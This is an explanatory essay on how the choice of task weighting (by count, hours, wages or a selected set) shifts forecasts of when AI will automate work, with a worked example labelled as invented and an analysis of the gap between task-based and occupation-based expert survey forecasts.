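# How the Weighting of Tasks Changes Forecasts of Transformative AI

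## What it means to weight tasks in a forecast

Task weighting is the choice of how much each piece of human work counts when a forecaster adds up what artificial intelligence (AI) can do. Many forecasts give the year when AI will be able to do some share of all tasks, such as half, 90% or all of them. To compute that share, a forecaster has to decide how much writing an email counts compared with delivering a baby. Forecasters have counted every distinct task equally, or weighted tasks by the hours people spend on them or by the wages those hours earn. Changing the weights can change the forecast date.

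A much-cited 2023 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues counted a work task as "exposed" to AI if a language model could at least halve the time it takes at equal quality. By that method, with minor tasks at half weight, 44% of a massage therapist's tasks are exposed, including drawing up treatment plans, keeping records and referring clients elsewhere. But in *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*, Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) put those same tasks at only 16% of the therapist's working time. The rest goes to tasks such as kneading muscles and sanitizing equipment.

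Both figures describe the same job and the same software, but the 16% is the relevant one for estimating how much of a therapist's day a chatbot could affect. Using the 44% for that purpose would be badly misleading.

### Tasks and the list they come from

A task is a unit of work that makes up part of a job. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the literature on predicting automation, uses the economist David Autor's definition, "a unit of work activity that produces output". Autor's examples include moving an object and performing a calculation, so the term is very broad.

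A task is also a kind of work rather than one occasion of doing it. In an example from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, writing prose is a task, and writing the third chapter of a particular novel is an instance of that task. An AI system might handle many instances (a product description, a short scene) long before anyone would agree that it can do the task.

The main reason to count tasks rather than jobs is that technology seldom removes a whole job at once. Computers changed nearly everything a secretary does, but there are still secretaries. A forecaster who only asks whether AI can replace a secretary will miss all of that change. The choice of unit also has a large effect on the estimates. Epoch AI cites a 2013 study by Frey and Osborne, who rated whole occupations and put about half of US employment at high risk of automation. In 2016, Arntz and colleagues reworked the exercise using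 the tasks within each job and put the high-risk share at 9% across the OECD countries. The two figures cover different places, but Epoch AI found that most of the task-based studies that followed Frey and Osborne also gave lower estimates than theirs.

A forecaster needs a list of tasks to talk about a share of them, and the usual source is O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. O\*NET has 1,016 occupational titles, 923 of them with detailed data. The current release of its *Task Statements* contains 18,838 tasks, or about 20 for each occupation with detailed data. The entry for massage therapists has 14, including massaging and kneading muscles and soft tissues, maintaining treatment records, and preparing and blending oils.

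The Department of Labor built this list to describe occupations, and its task count makes an awkward denominator for a forecast. Each task belongs to exactly one occupation, so keeping records about massage clients and keeping records about dental patients are two separate tasks, even if one piece of software could do both. The tasks also vary a lot in size. Hands-on massage takes up several of the 14, because kneading muscles and pressing on specific points of the body are listed separately. Suppose AI could do six of the 14 tasks, or 43%. If the Department merged kneading and pressing into one task, the share would rise to six of 13, or 46%, without any change in massage work or in what AI can do.

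O\*NET's *Task Ratings* cover the importance, relevance and frequency of tasks in 911 occupations, but O\*NET doesn't record how long tasks take. Anyone who wants to weight tasks by time has to estimate the times.

### Four weightings

The arithmetic is simple. Give each task *i* on the list a weight *wᵢ*, and make the weights sum to one. Let *aᵢ(t)* equal 1 if AI can do task *i* at date *t*, and 0 if it can't. The automated share at that date is the summed weight of the tasks AI can do:

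A(t) = w₁a₁(t) + w₂a₂(t) + … + wₙaₙ(t)

A forecast then needs a threshold, meaning the automated share at which its milestone has arrived, such as 50%, 90% or 100%. The forecast date is the first date at which A(t) reaches the threshold. The *a* terms depend on what AI systems can do, and evidence can settle them, at least in principle. The *w* terms come from the forecaster. (A strict yes or no for each task is a simplification, since a tool that halves the time for a task fits neither value. Epoch AI complains that much of the literature blurs full and partial automation.)

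Four ways of setting the weights cover most forecasts:

| Weighting | How much a task counts | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Count weight | The same as every other distinct task | How much of the variety of human work can AI do? |
| Time share | The fraction of working hours people spend on it | How many of the hours people now work could AI take over? |
| Wage share | The fraction of all wages paid for the time spent on it | How much of what employers now pay for could AI do? |
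| Selected set | Something if it matters for one chosen outcome, otherwise zero | Can AI do the work that leads to this outcome? |

Within a single job that pays by the hour, a task's share of time equals its share of wages. The median massage therapist in the US earns $28.10 an hour, whether filing records or massaging clients. The two weightings differ only when a forecaster adds up tasks across jobs. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports about 1.7 million software engineering jobs in the US with median pay of $133,000, and around 350,000 writing jobs at roughly $70,000. If both groups work similar hours, the engineers' tasks get about five times the weight of the writers' tasks by time and about nine times by wages. An AI system that codes well and writes badly will therefore look more advanced under a wage share than under a time share.

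A count weight depends only on how many tasks the list has for each occupation. An occupation with 28 tasks and hardly any workers therefore weighs twice as much as massage therapy, which has 14 tasks.

The selected set works differently because it leaves most of the economy out of the sum. Someone forecasting when AI could run an AI company's research without human help can give every massage task a weight of zero without making the forecast worse. They have to be more careful with the remaining tasks, because one of them may be a bottleneck task, which limits total output however well AI does the others. If so, a high automated share within the set is only weak evidence that AI can run the research alone.

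I would be odd to call any one of these weightings correct in general.

A union worried about lost hours and an investor estimating the size of the AI market want to know different things, so they have no reason to use the same weights.

### The weighting inside common definitions

Many forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people on all or nearly all cognitive tasks. The definitions differ, and most contain an unstated weighting of tasks.

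OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The natural reading of "most" is just over half of all work, weighted by wages or something similar. But it could also mean most kinds of valuable work, with each kind counted equally. The definition doesn't fix the year in which work is valued, which matters if AI lowers the price of the work it learns to do. It also doesn't exclude physical work, so a system that outperforms people at every desk job but can't do physical work might or might not qualify.

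Surveys of AI researchers tend to be more exact. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) defines the milestone as machines that can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Because the threshold is 100%, the size of the weights doesn't matter. A task worth a millionth of the total blocks the milestone just as much as one worth a tenth, so all that matters is which tasks are on the list. The questionnaire excludes some, such as serving on a jury, where being human is essential to the role.

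*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), another survey, sets its threshold at over 90% of economically relevant tasks, which it defines as the tasks in O\*NET. The wording doesn't mention hours or pay, so this looks like a count weight. AI could fail at nearly 1,900 tasks on the current list and still meet the threshold, and those tasks could include the main work of some very large occupations.

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson 2023) is unusual in stating its weights outright. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate "20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by 2020 economic value)" to when it could readily automate 100%. These base-year weights stay at their 2020 values however the economy changes afterwards. This keeps the target fixed, but the weights become outdated, and Davidson acknowledges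 that new tasks will appear over time. He defines cognitive tasks broadly, to include any part of a job that the brain does or that someone could do remotely, so a plumber looking at a pipe is partly doing cognitive work.

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or bigger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition doesn't mention tasks or set a percentage. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, later conceded that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it. The bar is high enough that *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) counts even AI-driven mass surveillance as falling far short.

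A task-based forecast of transformative AI has to assume what share of tasks must be automated to transform society. Davidson rejected 50% as the starting point for measuring takeoff because AI might already be having a roughly transformative impact by then. If that's right, transformative AI could arrive well before AGI as he defines it, which requires about 100%.

The thresholds shift most in press coverage. In a February 2026 interview with the *Financial Times*, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said that "most of those tasks will be fully automated" within 12 to 18 months. The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes him at more length. *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months* (Angelo, 2026) says in its headline that "all white-collar work" will be automated in that time. Changing "most" to "all" could add years to a forecast. "Most" is also vague without a weighting, because most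 of a lawyer's tasks by number might be small clerical ones that take up little of the week.

Specialists also switch between "all" and "most". FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts how prominent forecasters have changed their minds. It has "all" in the title but "most purely cognitive labor" in the definition, and its author admits that the shared definition is "a bit of a stretch" for some of the forecasters. The chart is still useful for seeing how each person's view moved, but it is much weaker evidence of how far apart two people are, since they may have had different milestones in mind.

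### Three meanings of "can do"

The *a* terms depend on what "AI can do this task" means, and it has at least three meanings. It can mean that the task is feasible for AI, so that some system can do it to the required standard, whatever the expense. It can mean that AI does the task more cheaply than a person. Or it can mean adoption, where employers actually hand the work over to AI. Exposure, the measure in the massage example, is weaker than any of these, since a person may still do half the work.

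Epoch AI's review found that most studies of automation deal with feasibility and neglect costs, incentives and the reorganization of work. Surveys are less consistent about whether they consider only feasibility. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* tells respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", but its milestone also requires machines to be cheaper than workers, so it depends on cost. *Forecasting AI Progress* only requires machines to be better than the median person paid to do the task in 2019. A task that AI does superbly at ten times a worker's wage would therefore meet the second survey's criterion but not the first's.

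Davidson uses "readily" to mean that organizations would profit from the engineering and reorganization needed to use AI for a task, and could finish that work within a year if they made it a priority. He also distinguishes performing a task from automating it, which requires enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who does the task. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* similarly notes that AI might be able to take over nearly all the remote research work at any single company while the world lacks the computing power to do so at every company at once.

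The gap between feasibility and adoption can be wide even for a small task. Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, wrote (2025) that Claude 4 Opus, then a leading model, could technically rewrite transcripts for the show. He still hired a person, because the model couldn't learn his preferences over time. Patel guessed that if AI progress had stopped at that point, less than 25% of white-collar employment would have disappeared, even with many tasks automated. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a human in any white-collar work. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Suleyman's 18 months, because Suleyman was talking about most tasks, while Patel wanted AI that could work as an employee.

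By February 2026, according to Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on GDPval, a benchmark of realistic job tasks, while the economic effects of AI remained muted. Slow adoption could explain some of this gap, but Epoch AI attributes more of it to the test, because benchmarks favor clean, self-contained tasks and real jobs are full of messy ones. On that view, the *a* terms for the real tasks were still mostly zero, and a high score on the cleaner versions was weak evidence about them.

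In a 2018 survey, Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked 203 people at machine learning conferences what fraction of human tasks AI could automate, at the time and in the future. According to Epoch AI, they did not define "automatable" or specify what the percentages were percentages of. The answers for ten years ahead ranged from 10% to 100%. Some of that spread must be real disagreement about AI, but we cannot tell how much, because one respondent may have been counting tasks that were feasible in a lab while another was thinking of hours of work that companies would hand over to AI.

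## How a change of weights becomes a change of date

A forecast date depends on the year in which AI becomes able to do each task and on how much each task weighs. If *Tᵢ* is the year in which task *i* becomes automatable, the formula for the automated share becomes:

A(t) = the sum of wᵢ over all tasks with Tᵢ ≤ t

The weights stay fixed throughout, as base-year weights do.

One way to find the forecast date is to list the tasks in the order in which AI learns to do them, then add up their weights until the total reaches the threshold. The forecast date is the year of the task that brings the total to the threshold. This is a weighted quantile of the task dates, or the weighted median if the threshold is 50%. Changing the weights can change which task that is, but the order and years of the tasks stay the same, so the date can't fall before the first task's year or after the last one's.

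### A worked example with invented figures

All the figures in this example are invented. The example divides human work into five groups and assumes that AI becomes able to do everything in a group in a single year.

| Group of tasks | Count weight (%) | Time share (%) | Wage share (%) | Year automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records and routine text | 35 | 15 | 12 | 2026 |
| Analysis, drafting and code | 20 | 18 | 35 | 2028 |
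| AI research | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2029 |
| Management and face-to-face work | 20 | 25 | 33 | 2033 |
| Physical work | 24 | 41 | 19 | 2040 |

Physical work takes up 41% of the hours here but earns only 19% of the wages, because it pays less than the other work. Records and routine text make up over a third of the list but take up much less of the working day. Adding up each column from the top gives the automated share in each year, and the forecast dates follow from that:

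| Weighting | 2026 | 2028 | 2029 | 2033 | 2040 | Date at 50% | Date at 80% | Date at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count weight | 35% | 55% | 56% | 76% | 100% | 2028 | 2040 | 2040 |
| Time share | 15% | 33% | 34% | 59% | 100% | 2033 | 2040 | 2040 |
| Wage share | 12% | 47% | 48% | 81% | 100% | 2033 | 2033 | 2040 |
| AI research only | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2029 | 2029 | 2029 |

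In this example, two forecasters agree completely about what AI will be able to do and when, but one counts tasks and the other weights them by wages. The one who counts tasks expects AI to reach the 50% threshold in 2028, five years before the wage-weighted date. At an 80% threshold the order reverses, and the wage-weighted date comes seven years before the count-weighted one. This happens because counting gives more weight than wages do to the group of tasks AI learns first, but also to physical work. Count weights therefore can't be called optimistic or pessimistic without naming a threshold.

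The reversal is sensitive to the threshold and happens only above 76% and up to 81%. At 75%, weighting by counts and weighting by wages both give 2033, and at 82% both give 2040. The wage-weighted date at 50% is also sensitive, because lowering the threshold to 47% would bring it forward from 2033 to 2028.

Real data also show these jumps, though invented blocks of work exaggerate them. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) scores each US occupation by adding up its tasks' exposure to AI, weighted by estimated time so that something a worker does all day counts for more than something they do occasionally. It then counts the workers in occupations that score above 0.5. That count depends heavily on how much credit a task gets if AI could only speed it up with extra software or the ability to interpret images. Under the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, raising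 that credit from a quarter to a half increases the count from 10.5 million to 36.2 million. Under an index that Mouchel and colleagues built from newer ratings and records of Claude use, the count rises from 16.8 million to 30.1 million. Raising the credit changes the *a* terms rather than the weights, but the cause of the jump is similar, since many workers are in occupations close to the cutoff.

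AI research makes up 1% of the total under all three economy-wide weightings, so it barely affects the first three rows. When it gets all the weight, the date is 2029 at every threshold. The example also treats the task dates as independent, which is especially doubtful for AI research. If AI could do AI research in 2029, it might be able to do physical work before 2040. The 1% weight reflects how much AI research people do now and doesn't account for how much that research could speed up everything else.

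### Why the weights drop out at 100%

At a 100% threshold, the three economy-wide weightings all give 2040 because the size of the weights doesn't matter as long as they are all above zero. The same is true of the survey milestone of machines doing every task. The research-only forecast differs because it gives the other groups a weight of zero.

This agreement isn't very reassuring, because the 100% date depends entirely on the hardest task on the list. If physical work became automatable in 2060 instead of 2040, all three 100% dates would be twenty years later, while the 50% dates wouldn't change. If AI never learns one of the tasks, the 100% date never arrives under any of these weightings.

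*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) includes both possibilities in an economic model. Instead of a list of tasks, it uses a curve, Φ, which gives the share of tasks at or below each level of complexity. AI can do everything below a frontier that rises as computing improves, so the automated share is the height of the curve at the frontier. In two of the scenarios, human tasks have a maximum complexity, which the frontier passes after 20 years in one and after five in the other. Those numbers come from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. In the "business-as-usual" scenario there is no maximum, so the automated share approaches 100% but never reaches it. When AI will do *all* tasks therefore depends partly on whether the difficulty of human work has an upper limit, and reweighting the tasks can't settle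 that.

The weights start to matter again just below 100%. A 99% threshold can be met while any group of tasks that makes up 1% of the total weight remains unautomated. In the example, if AI research rather than physical work were the last group to become automatable, a 99% forecast would leave it out.

### From a gap in share to a gap in years

If the list has many small tasks, the automated share rises fairly smoothly. Changing the weights then shifts the date by roughly the gap between the two shares divided by the yearly rise of the lower one. For example, if one weighting reaches 50% when another is at 40%, and the second is rising by five percentage points a year, the second will reach 50% about two years later.

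The rule fails on the five-group example. In 2028 the wage share is eight points behind the count. It rises by about ten points a year on average between 2026 and 2033, so the rule predicts a delay of less than a year. The actual delay at the 50% threshold is five years, because the wage share gains only one point from 2028 until management work becomes automatable in 2033. The rule is unreliable when the curve is flat near the threshold, so it helps to check the curve before using it.

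*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides a measured pace. In it, people with relevant job experience made over 60,000 evaluations of work by 41 language models on text-based tasks drawn from O\*NET. For the best models of each period, the share of answers that were usable without edits rose by 7.9 to 10 percentage points a year between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. At that pace, a ten-point gap corresponds to 12 to 15 months. This is only a rough guide to the pace for the whole economy, because it measures success on individual attempts and the study leaves out purely physical work.

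The pace of improvement also changes as success rates rise. Mertens and colleagues fit an S-shaped (logistic) curve, which is steepest in the middle and flattens toward the top. If the trend continues, success rates would reach 88% to 97% by 2030 for work of minimally sufficient quality, but would not be near-perfect at the quality of an average worker until about 2035. On a logistic curve, going from 85% to 95% takes about 2.7 times as long as going from 60% to 70%. A ten-point gap between weightings that shifts the date by little more than a year in the middle would therefore shift it by over three years near the top. But gaps between weightings tend to shrink near the top, because no success rate can exceed 100%.

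Different assumptions about the pace of automation can matter far more than this. Korinek and Suh start all their scenarios with about 61% of tasks already automated, a figure they chose to match labor's share of income rather than to measure AI. The automated share then rises by about two points a year in the 20-year scenario and about eight in the five-year one. If two weightings differ by ten points, their dates therefore differ by about five years in the first scenario and 15 months in the second. In the business-as-usual scenario, only 1% of the remaining tasks are automated each year, so the next ten points take 29 years.

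Weights also matter less when AI improves at everything together. If AI had the same success rate on every task, the average would be the same under any weights. Mertens and colleagues found that average success varied only moderately across 22 job families, from 49.8% for legal work to 69% for installation, maintenance and repair (counting only the text-based parts of those jobs). A weighted average always lies between its lowest and highest values, so reweighting these families could move the average by at most 19 points, or about two years at the measured pace. Any realistic reweighting would move it much less. Shifts as large as those in the invented example require a list of tasks with very different dates, such as desk work and physical work.

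### How large the gap can get

There is a limit on how far apart two weightings can be, and finding it doesn't require any forecast about AI. If the two sets of weights are *u* and *v*, the gap between their automated shares can never exceed half the summed absolute differences:

|A_u(t) − A_v(t)| ≤ ½ (|u₁ − v₁| + |u₂ − v₂| + … + |uₙ − vₙ|)

For the count weights and time shares in the example, the differences are 20, 2, 0, 5 and 17 points. They add up to 44, so the gap can't be more than half that, or 22 points. The gap reaches 22 points in 2028, when the count is at 55% and the time share is at 33%.

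The summed differences are halved because both sets of weights add up to 100%. If weighting by counts adds 22 points to some groups, it must take 22 points from others, and the sum includes both. The gap is largest when AI can do all the groups that one weighting favors and none that the other favors. This is the case in 2028, because AI can do the records and analysis groups but not management or physical work.

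A limit on the gap between the two shares limits the number of years between their dates only if the lower share also rises at some minimum pace. Otherwise, even a tiny gap can last for decades. If the lower share always rises by at least five points a year, for example, a 22-point limit on the gap means the dates can be at most 4.4 years apart.

Within a single job, the share of tasks exposed to AI can differ greatly from the share of working time those tasks take up. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that 37% of an actuary's tasks are highly exposed, but that those tasks fill 89% of the working time. For forest and conservation workers, 29% of tasks are highly exposed, but they fill only about 4% of the time. These figures measure exposure rather than automation, but weighting tasks by time would change the share of work counted as automated in the same way. Switching from task counts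 to working time could therefore move a forecast for actuaries by many years in one direction and a forecast for forest workers in the other.

### How the list is cut

Count weights depend on how finely someone has divided the work, as the merging of two massage tasks showed. Time and wage shares mostly avoid this defect. On a list of *n* tasks, each has a count weight of 1/n. If an editor splits one task into ten, the pieces together have a weight of 10/(n + 9), which on a list as long as O\*NET's is almost exactly ten times the original weight. The task's time and wage shares stay the same, because the pieces together take the same hours and earn the same pay.

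Other kinds of index have the same problem. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) warns that equal weighting "does not mean 'no weights'", and that a category with more items gets a higher weight. A forecaster who counts tasks equally is in effect letting the editors of the task list choose the weights.

Splitting or merging tasks can easily move a date, even if nothing changes about anyone's job or about AI. Suppose the list in the invented example has 100 tasks. If an editor splits two of the 24 physical tasks into ten pieces each, the list grows to 118, and the 55 tasks that AI can do by 2028 make up 47% of it. The 50% date moves from 2028 to 2033. If the editor instead merges six of the original physical tasks into one, the list shrinks to 95. The 76 tasks that AI can do by 2033 are then exactly 80% of it, and the 80% date moves from 2040 to 2033.

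Real task lists divide some jobs more finely than others, which changes the shares. Splitting every task into the same number of pieces would leave them unchanged. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues, 2025) compares O\*NET with ISCO-08, the international classification of occupations. Human resources managers have 23 tasks in O\*NET and 11 in ISCO-08, while economists have 13 and 12. Under count weights, the managers therefore count for 77% more than the economists in O\*NET and slightly less in ISCO-08. Even a single job description doesn't have a definite number of tasks. In the paper's sample of 200 from the UK Civil Service, a language model found an average of 12 tasks in each and a human reviewer found eight.

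Official lists also change over time. Vestrelli and Fronzetti Colladon (2026), in *Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth*, extracted 114,873 task entries from the 1977 *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, the predecessor of O\*NET, and only 20,024 from the 2018 edition of O\*NET. The older list covers many more occupations, so it has fewer tasks for each one, about nine compared with 21. Some of the differences come from real changes in work, and others come from editing. Fitting custom equipment to cars was one task in 1977 but corresponds to two in O\*NET: working out what the customer wants and installing the equipment. O\*NET also folds a task about reading work orders for tube inspection into a general one about reading work orders.

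According to *Working with AI* (2025), O\*NET's tasks map to about 2,000 detailed work activities, which O\*NET groups into 332 intermediate activities and then 41 generalized ones. A forecaster could count at any of these levels and get a different automated share from the same evidence. The "atomistic" tasks in Korinek and Suh's model are far smaller than O\*NET's tasks. Teaching economic theory, for example, breaks up into recalling theories, preparing slides, answering questions, grading problem sets and more. Since there is no obvious place to stop dividing, it is hard to defend any particular count as the true number of tasks.

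Splitting tasks can also change forecasts weighted by time or wages. It doesn't change a task's total weight, but the pieces may become automatable in different years. In the invented example, management and face-to-face work has a wage share of 33% and can't be automated until 2033. Suppose a finer list separates out some management paperwork, with a wage share of 5%, that AI can do in 2028. The automated share in 2028 rises from 47% to 52%, so the wage-weighted date for 50% automation moves from 2033 to 2028. If AI can't do the whole task until it can do every piece, a finer list can make a time-weighted or wage-weighted date earlier but not later.

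## Surveys of AI experts: tasks, occupations and thresholds

Most surveys of AI experts don't give respondents a list of tasks, so respondents have to imagine the tasks and any weights themselves. A small change in a question's wording can therefore change what they are forecasting.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues the year before. Some forecast when machines would be able to do every task, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others forecast when machines would be able to do every occupation, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2116.

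Both dates reflect what researchers believed in October 2023, but the 69-year gap between them still needs explaining because the two questions look almost identical.

### The two questions

The task question was about "high-level machine intelligence", the survey's term for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. The occupation question was about "full automation of labor", the point at which it would be possible to build machines that beat people on both quality and cost in every occupation. In the question's wording, "the task" means a whole occupation, which may have confused respondents. Both questions excluded work such as jury service and included an instruction to think about feasibility.

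The survey team assigned the questions at random, and 1,714 people answered about tasks and 774 about occupations. With groups that large, differences between the people in each group can't plausibly explain the 69-year gap between their forecasts.

The gap also wasn't new. In 2016, a survey of 352 researchers gave 45 years for all tasks and 122 years for all jobs, as Grace, Salvatier and colleagues reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives dates for all three rounds, with a slight revision for 2016:

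| Survey | 50% chance of every task | 50% chance of every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The answers to the two questions are much closer at low probabilities. The 2023 respondents gave a 10% chance that AI could do every task by 2027, and the same chance that it could do every occupation by 2037.

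These dates come from fitting a curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves, so the method might have created the gap. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found the gap in the raw answers too. Half the respondents gave the number of years until they expected a given probability. For a 50% chance, their median was 20 years for tasks and 70 for occupations. The other half gave a probability for a fixed number of years ahead. For 20 years, their median was 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations.

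Adamczewski also found that the occupation answers for 2080 and 2100 were split between one large cluster of respondents who put the chance of full automation near zero and another who put it near certainty. The average date of 2116 does not show this split.

His own analysis pools the two questions and gets a median of 2073. Pooling makes sense if both questions are noisy measurements of one belief, but if respondents had two different events in mind, 2073 is not a forecast of either. He still has a point about selective reporting, because he found that the task date had been reported far more widely than the occupation date, so many readers will have seen only the earlier date.

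### Why weights can't produce the gap

Both questions set the threshold at 100%, where the size of the weights doesn't matter. The forecasts also put full automation of labor later than high-level machine intelligence. It should arrive no later, because machines that can do every task can do all the tasks in every occupation. It could even arrive earlier, because automating a job can remove some of its tasks, such as logging a truck driver's hours.

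People are paid to decide what to do next and to fit the pieces of a job together, so "every task" ought to include that work. One reply is that this work makes a job more than a list of tasks, but that holds only if respondents understood "task" more narrowly than the question's wording implies.

Respondents may have left some tasks out, which amounts to giving those tasks a weight of zero. After testing the questions, the survey team thought some people might include physical work when they imagine automating occupations but not tasks. That could produce a gap, but probably not one of 69 years. The respondents to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* expected AI to be able to fold laundry within ten years and install the wiring in a new home within 17. When asked for an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they most often named computer and mathematical work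 (91 answers), followed by science (77), rather than manual jobs.

### Thinking about whole jobs

Perhaps "every task" brings to mind a typical task, while "every occupation" brings to mind the hardest part of a hard job. The 2016 survey has some evidence for this, because it also covered individual occupations. Grace and colleagues broke the answers down by where respondents had taken their first degree:

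| Region of first degree | Every task | AI researcher | Surgeon | Truck driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 30 years | 109 years | 31 years | 10 years |
| North America | 74 years | 124 years | 41 years | 11 years |

In both regions, respondents expected AI to take decades longer to do their own job than to do every task. These forecasts are inconsistent if "every task" includes AI research, so the gap can't be fully explained by respondents thinking of some obscure occupation as the last to be automated.

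Researchers don't always give a late date when they think about a whole job, as the truck driver and surgeon columns show. They know in detail what makes AI research difficult but may know much less about driving a truck. They may also overrate their own work.

The order of the questions could have strengthened this effect. Before forecasting full automation, the occupation group forecast dates for four specific jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and named a job they expected to be among the last automated. The task group did not answer these questions first. Only the task group was told to assume that science continues without major disruption, but this could explain the gap only if the occupation group expected a very long disruption.

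Despite the instructions, some respondents may also have forecast when occupations would actually be automated rather than when they could be. Automating "all occupations" sounds like the end of employment, which many people expect to come late or not at all. In a 2026 survey of economists, the median forecast for 2050 under rapid AI progress was that 55% of adults would still be in the US labor force, compared with 62.6% in 2025, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*. Someone with that view could easily put the end of all jobs in the next century. No survey here separates the two readings, so this explanation is a guess.

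The wording of a question can change these dates even when the event is the same and the wording shouldn't matter. In 2023, respondents who were asked to name a year for a fixed probability gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years. The figure was 34 years for those asked to give probabilities for fixed years. This difference can't explain the gap between tasks and occupations, because the people asked about tasks and those asked about occupations had the same mix of formats.

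The survey team also estimated the date a third way, by asking researchers how far their own area had come toward human level since they joined it and then extrapolating. The median was 19 years, close to the 24 years for every task and far from the 93 for every occupation. This mildly supports the earlier date, though reaching human level in one area is easier than reaching it in all of them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* does not explain the gap between the task and occupation forecasts.

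### The last few percent

Respondents might also read "every task" as "nearly every task". Below 100%, a given share of occupations is much harder to automate completely than the same share of tasks. Suppose each occupation has 20 tasks, about the O\*NET average, and the tasks AI can't do are scattered at random. If AI can do 95% of tasks, it can do every task in only 36% of occupations. If it can do 99% of tasks, it can do every task in 82% of occupations. A respondent who pictures 95% of tasks for one question and complete occupations for the other would give very different dates for the two.

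This explanation holds only if the last few percent of tasks take a long time, and AI researchers have said they expect that. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in summer 2018 and got 164 complete responses. It defined human tasks as "all unique tasks that humans are currently paid to do" and required AI to match a typical human. Epoch AI's complaint that the survey didn't specify what its percentages were percentages of is therefore a little harsh. The word "unique" suggests weighting tasks by count, although nobody had a list of tasks to count.

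The median respondent thought AI could already do 21.5% of those tasks, and would reach 40% in five years and 60% in ten. The median respondent also gave a 50% chance of AI systems collectively doing 90% of tasks within 25 years (by 2043) and 99% within 50 years (by 2068).

Five respondents gave answers implying that the threshold of 50% of tasks would never be reached, and 15 did so for 99%. Going from 90% to 99% accounts for only 25 years, but a gap of 70 years is not very surprising if some people expect the final 1% to take many decades more.

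A 2012 survey also offers a hint that asking about occupations isn't what makes forecast dates late. It defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can do most professions at least as well as a typical person. Even though the question was about whole jobs, this loose threshold produced an early median date of 2040. The comparison is rough because over 40% of the respondents came from groups devoted to AGI, which gave the earliest dates.

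By contrast, *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that its main sample of AI researchers, surveyed in 2019, gave a 50% chance that by 2060 machines would do over 90% of O\*NET tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Applying the same method to the 2016 survey's answers about machines doing *every* task gives 2058. The 2019 survey set a lower threshold and didn't require machines to be cheaper than people, so its date should have been clearly earlier, but it was two years later.

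Experts might have shifted towards later dates between the 2016 and 2019 surveys, offsetting the effect of the easier definition. The 2019 team checked this by putting the old "every task" question to people who had answered it in 2016. Among the 49 with usable answers to both, the date moved from 2062 to 2076. If the whole field had shifted by the same 14 years, the 2016 date of 2058 would have become 2072, and the easier definition would have made the forecast about 12 years earlier. But the shift among those 49 people wasn't statistically significant, so it is weak evidence.

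The way the surveys presented the thresholds may explain the conflict. In 2018, each person answered for 50%, then 90%, then 99%, so the differences were hard to miss. In 2019, each person saw only one definition, and those asked about "every task" may well have been thinking of something closer to 90%. If so, 2047 was not really a forecast for 100%. This explanation fits the evidence better than any other single one, but a proper test would randomly assign people to "90% of tasks", "every task" and "every occupation" in the same survey.

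### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

Newer forecasts tend to cover a narrower range of work. In 2023, the median forecast for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2039. By 2025, it was 2031. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that the Metaculus definition includes robotics but not carrying out long projects or having new scientific insights. An AI system could meet this definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Metaculus forecasters also seem to be unusually interested in AI.

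*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced a more systematic effort, a monthly survey of experts and the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the April–May 2026 round, which defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, outperforms a top-10% professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system was allowed to cost up to five times as much as human labor.

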